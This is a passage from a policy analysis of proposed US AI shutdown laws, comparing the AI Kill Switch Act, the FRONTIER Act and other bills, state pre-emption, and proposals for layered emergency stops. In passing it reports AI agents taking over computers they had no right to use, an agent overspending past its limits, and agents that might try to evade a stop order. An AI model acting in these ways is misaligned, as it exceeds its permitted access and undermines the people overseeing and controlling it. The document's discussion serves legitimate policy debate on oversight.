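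The power to stop a model has a much higher threshold, as the comparison shows:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Internal use of a model | Unclear | Covered |
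| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Conditions for lifting the order | None stated | Each order must state them |
| Maximum penalty for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Duty to keep a stop ready | Yes | None in the sponsors' summary |

The bills would work better together than separately. The FRONTIER Act lets officials issue an order before harm occurs, but its sponsors' summary lists no duty for the company to be ready to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act includes that duty, but officials have to wait for an incident before they can act.

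Combining the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9917 would take some redrafting. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. H.R. 9917 doesn't refer to it, so a DHS order based on such a risk might be unenforceable if Congress passed both bills unchanged.

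### What would happen to state laws

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

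Federal duties would replace much of what those laws require, but perhaps not immediately. The framework and the first audit are due a year after enactment at the earliest, and section 9 has no matching delay. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal ones applied.

States could still regulate companies that only deploy a model. The travel-software company would probably count as one if it hadn't trained or built a model itself. A state could therefore require it to test the complete agent and give its customers the results. None of the three frontier laws requires this.

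California's executive order of 18 September 2026 concerns verified shutdown mechanisms, and the New York City Council also has a shutdown proposal. The three areas don't explicitly include shutdown mechanisms, so the FRONTIER Act wouldn't clearly override a duty to have one. It might override a requirement for an outsider to verify the mechanism, because third-party verification is one of the three areas. States could still set conditions for the AI systems they buy.

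Pre-emption has been the most divisive part of federal AI policy for more than a year. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Sponsors had by then cut it from ten years to five and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband money. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

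The FRONTIER Act's clause is already narrower than its sponsors' first attempt. Their June draft would have pre-empted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws, creating a "federal floor". It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. No bill text had followed a week later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

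### Bills about agents and buttons

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of these federal bills written for agents. Its sponsors, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want NIST to develop standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. These standards would fill a gap, because an employer can't stop agents it doesn't know its staff have installed.

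Gottheimer overstates his bill when he says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). Drivers must have a licence, whereas NIST standards are normally voluntary. He also told CBS News that the government should test new models before their release (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*), but the reported contents of his bill include no such requirement.

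Sen. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection blocks. Sen. Rand Paul objected, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

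A bill by Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban companies from developing a superintelligent system, which would avoid the question of how to stop one. The ban wouldn't affect ordinary agents, such as one that books flights.

| Proposal | Position on 4 December 2026 | What the employer in the Copenhagen case would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee | The agent's test results, and a stop duty on its provider |
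| FRONTIER Act | In two House committees; Trahan is revising it | Tests of the agent, and any rule for failures short of catastrophe |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | A binding duty on the provider |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Pending in the Senate after the failed shortcut | Test results, and a say in when the company presses the button |
| California's executive order | Issued on 18 September | A right of its own, since a governor's order directs state agencies |
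| New York City Council's proposal | A proposal | Anything it can enforce |

### What Perez and the Index's authors would add

Perez proposes requiring companies to keep the ability to stop an agent at each site where a stop is possible, instead of relying on one switch. In the travel case, the model company would have to be able to halt the model, the travel-software company the scaffold and the payment tool, and the cloud provider the servers. This fits the way companies build agents much better than H.R. 9917 does. But each switch would need protection, and somebody would have to coordinate the switches because a halt at one site can leave another waiting for a response that never comes.

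He also wants public authorities to have emergency powers over infrastructure. These would help when the developer can't or won't act, or when nobody yet knows who the developer is, as happened to Hugging Face in July. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, raises a similar case, in which one developer notices a serious fault in another company's system and loses hours or days finding someone who can shut it down. But a power over infrastructure could also stop thousands of harmless programs on the same servers, so it is better kept as a last resort.

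His third proposal, access to evidence, matters both for ordering a stop and for challenging one. H.R. 9917 would let DHS demand documents and testimony. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to show a developer all the information behind an order, but only if the developer asks for a hearing. A business that depends on the model would get neither the evidence nor a hearing.

Perez's final proposal, fallbacks for a stop that fails, is the easiest to try. The travel-software company could write down that if the agent doesn't halt within a minute, the employer blocks the card, and if that fails, the bank refuses the payments. H.R. 9917 requires a company to confirm that it has carried out an order, but doesn't specify a next step if the shutdown doesn't work.

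Staufer and colleagues want developers to disclose safety information about agents in a structured way. If every provider had to report the same items, readers could see what was missing, and a buyer could compare two AI travel agents without a team of researchers. Requiring numbers, such as how many forbidden purchases went through, would make it harder to complete the report without serious testing.

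The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, because it would let the under secretary set the format of published reports, but those reports would cover frontier models and catastrophic risks. Another pending bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards on training data, algorithms and data collection, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Under the bill as described there, a buyer wouldn't learn how often an agent ignores a spending limit.

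### Who decides, and how they might misuse the power

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This objection is strong against a rule that only requires a kill switch, but weaker against the two House bills, which specify the official, the trigger and the possible measures. The FRONTIER Act has the strictest evidence requirement, since a final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis.

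The US government can already stop a model, and did so in June under fewer rules than either bill contains. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the order against Anthropic exposed enormous power with no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A statute could restrict that power as well as create a new one. The FRONTIER Act tries to restrict it, but only for actions based substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that gave a different reason, such as foreign access to American technology, could still use export controls.

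Political misuse is a serious worry with both bills. An administration that disliked a company could declare an incident and issue an order against it. Under H.R. 9917, that order would have no expiry date, and the company's first appeal would go to the department that issued it. The FRONTIER Act has better protections, including notice to Congress within three days, publication of final orders, and a hearing at which the government must justify its action. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A wrongful order could therefore last 45 days without ordinary court review, long enough to ruin a product launch. A judge could reasonably review it within a week.

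Kennedy would leave the switch with the company. That removes most of the political danger, but it relies on people who might have commercial reasons to keep the system running, or who might misread an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. A government power that courts can review quickly seems better for catastrophic risks, but the employer should have the switch for an AI travel agent that overspends.

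### Services that depend on the model

When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. H.R. 9917's revenue threshold would normally exempt the doctor's software, but the exemption wouldn't protect the doctor if the software ran on a model that DHS had shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses, and Anthropic's customers experienced such an interruption in June.

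The bill relies mainly on backup systems. These could work for a chatbot but are less reliable for agents, since another model may behave differently with the same tools. A hospital or an airline would need to test its agent on the backup model in advance, which the bill does not require.

Narrower stops would cause less disruption. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". Because the claim comes from the seller, it needs a drill to confirm it. Still, the product shows that one agent can be stopped without stopping the model for everyone.

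The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger charge in its title. A switch could, for example, cause a disaster if an attacker used it to turn off a model that power companies or hospitals relied on. Large AI companies can already turn off their own services, so this risk exists with or without the bill. It is a good reason to protect the switch and require more than one person to approve a full shutdown, but not much of a reason to have no switch.

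### Stops that come too late or miss copies

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead of shutdown mechanisms. He told NBC that there aren't yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The Hugging Face case partly contradicts him, since OpenAI's agents did take over computers that weren't theirs. But OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening, so he is right that monitoring was the weaker safeguard. The two measures complement each other, and a law could require both.

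Actions that nobody can undo are a stronger argument for Gates's priority. None of the proposals would recover a non-refundable fare or unsend a rejection email. H.R. 9917's requirement to preserve records would help people find out what the agent did, and its backup provision might keep a service running, but neither would undo the action. A rule for agents would have to apply before they act, for example by requiring the kind of approval Bristows suggests for serious actions.

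Open-weight models are even harder to shut down, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't turn off a copy on somebody else's computer. H.R. 9917 focuses on hosted services and similar access, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions.

The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It would not bind an unaffiliated person who has already downloaded the weights and works alone.

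Stopping such a copy would require disabling the computer it runs on. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. This would not affect chips already sold without the feature, and a licence system covering most of the world's AI chips would be an even more tempting target than a company's switch. The difficulty of stopping copies of open-weight models is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights. It doesn't weaken the case for stop duties for hosted agents, which their providers can still shut down.

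DW makes the more basic objection that even a successful bill would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The bill includes large daily penalties and inspections to secure that cooperation. These would probably persuade a company with time to weigh them, but they can't speed up a slow shutdown.

### Disclosure that helps attackers, and costs for small firms

Both House bills keep some safety information confidential because it would help attackers. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact their publications to protect safeguards and cybersecurity, and exempts verifiers' reports from federal public-records law. H.R. 9917 goes further by exempting all non-public information that companies submit to DHS from federal, state and local disclosure laws.

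That is too broad for buyers, because it covers failure rates as well as the details of attacks. A better rule would give regulators the full results at once, give buyers the failure rates under a confidentiality agreement, and give the public a summary after a fixed period for repairs.

The sponsors' main reason for high thresholds is cost. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes the argument that applying the FRONTIER Act only to companies with large research budgets lets smaller ones spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill would also replace several sets of state rules with a single set, which should save money even for the companies it covers.

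For agents, though, the thresholds exempt many of the companies with the least published evidence. A small travel-software company can't afford a licensed verifier, but it can run 500 simulated purchases and one shutdown drill before each major update. A light requirement like this could depend on what the agent can do, such as spend money or delete files, rather than on how much its maker earns. Under such a rule, a company whose agent only drafts emails for a person to send would have almost nothing to report.

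### The president and the end of this Congress

Trump opposes most new restrictions on AI companies. In September, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He prefers the voluntary accord he signed with six company heads that month. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March, but AP's list of its subjects (child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education) does not include emergency stops.

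Lieu still hopes to pass his bill before January. He told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, which gives him some more influence. PolicyRisk (2026) shows that the bill had at least eleven cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans. But it was still in committee in late November, and neither chamber has much time left.

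If this Congress ends without passing these bills, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, with new numbers and committee referrals. They can also change the text then, which would be a good time to fix the testing exclusion.

The new Congress will be friendlier to new rules. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, so a bill will probably need either his agreement or enough Republican votes to override him.

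Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Lawmakers still disagree about pre-emption, and a compromise could take most of 2027. Even if Lieu's bill became law on the last day of this Congress, DHS's rules on maintaining an emergency stop wouldn't be due until April 2027.
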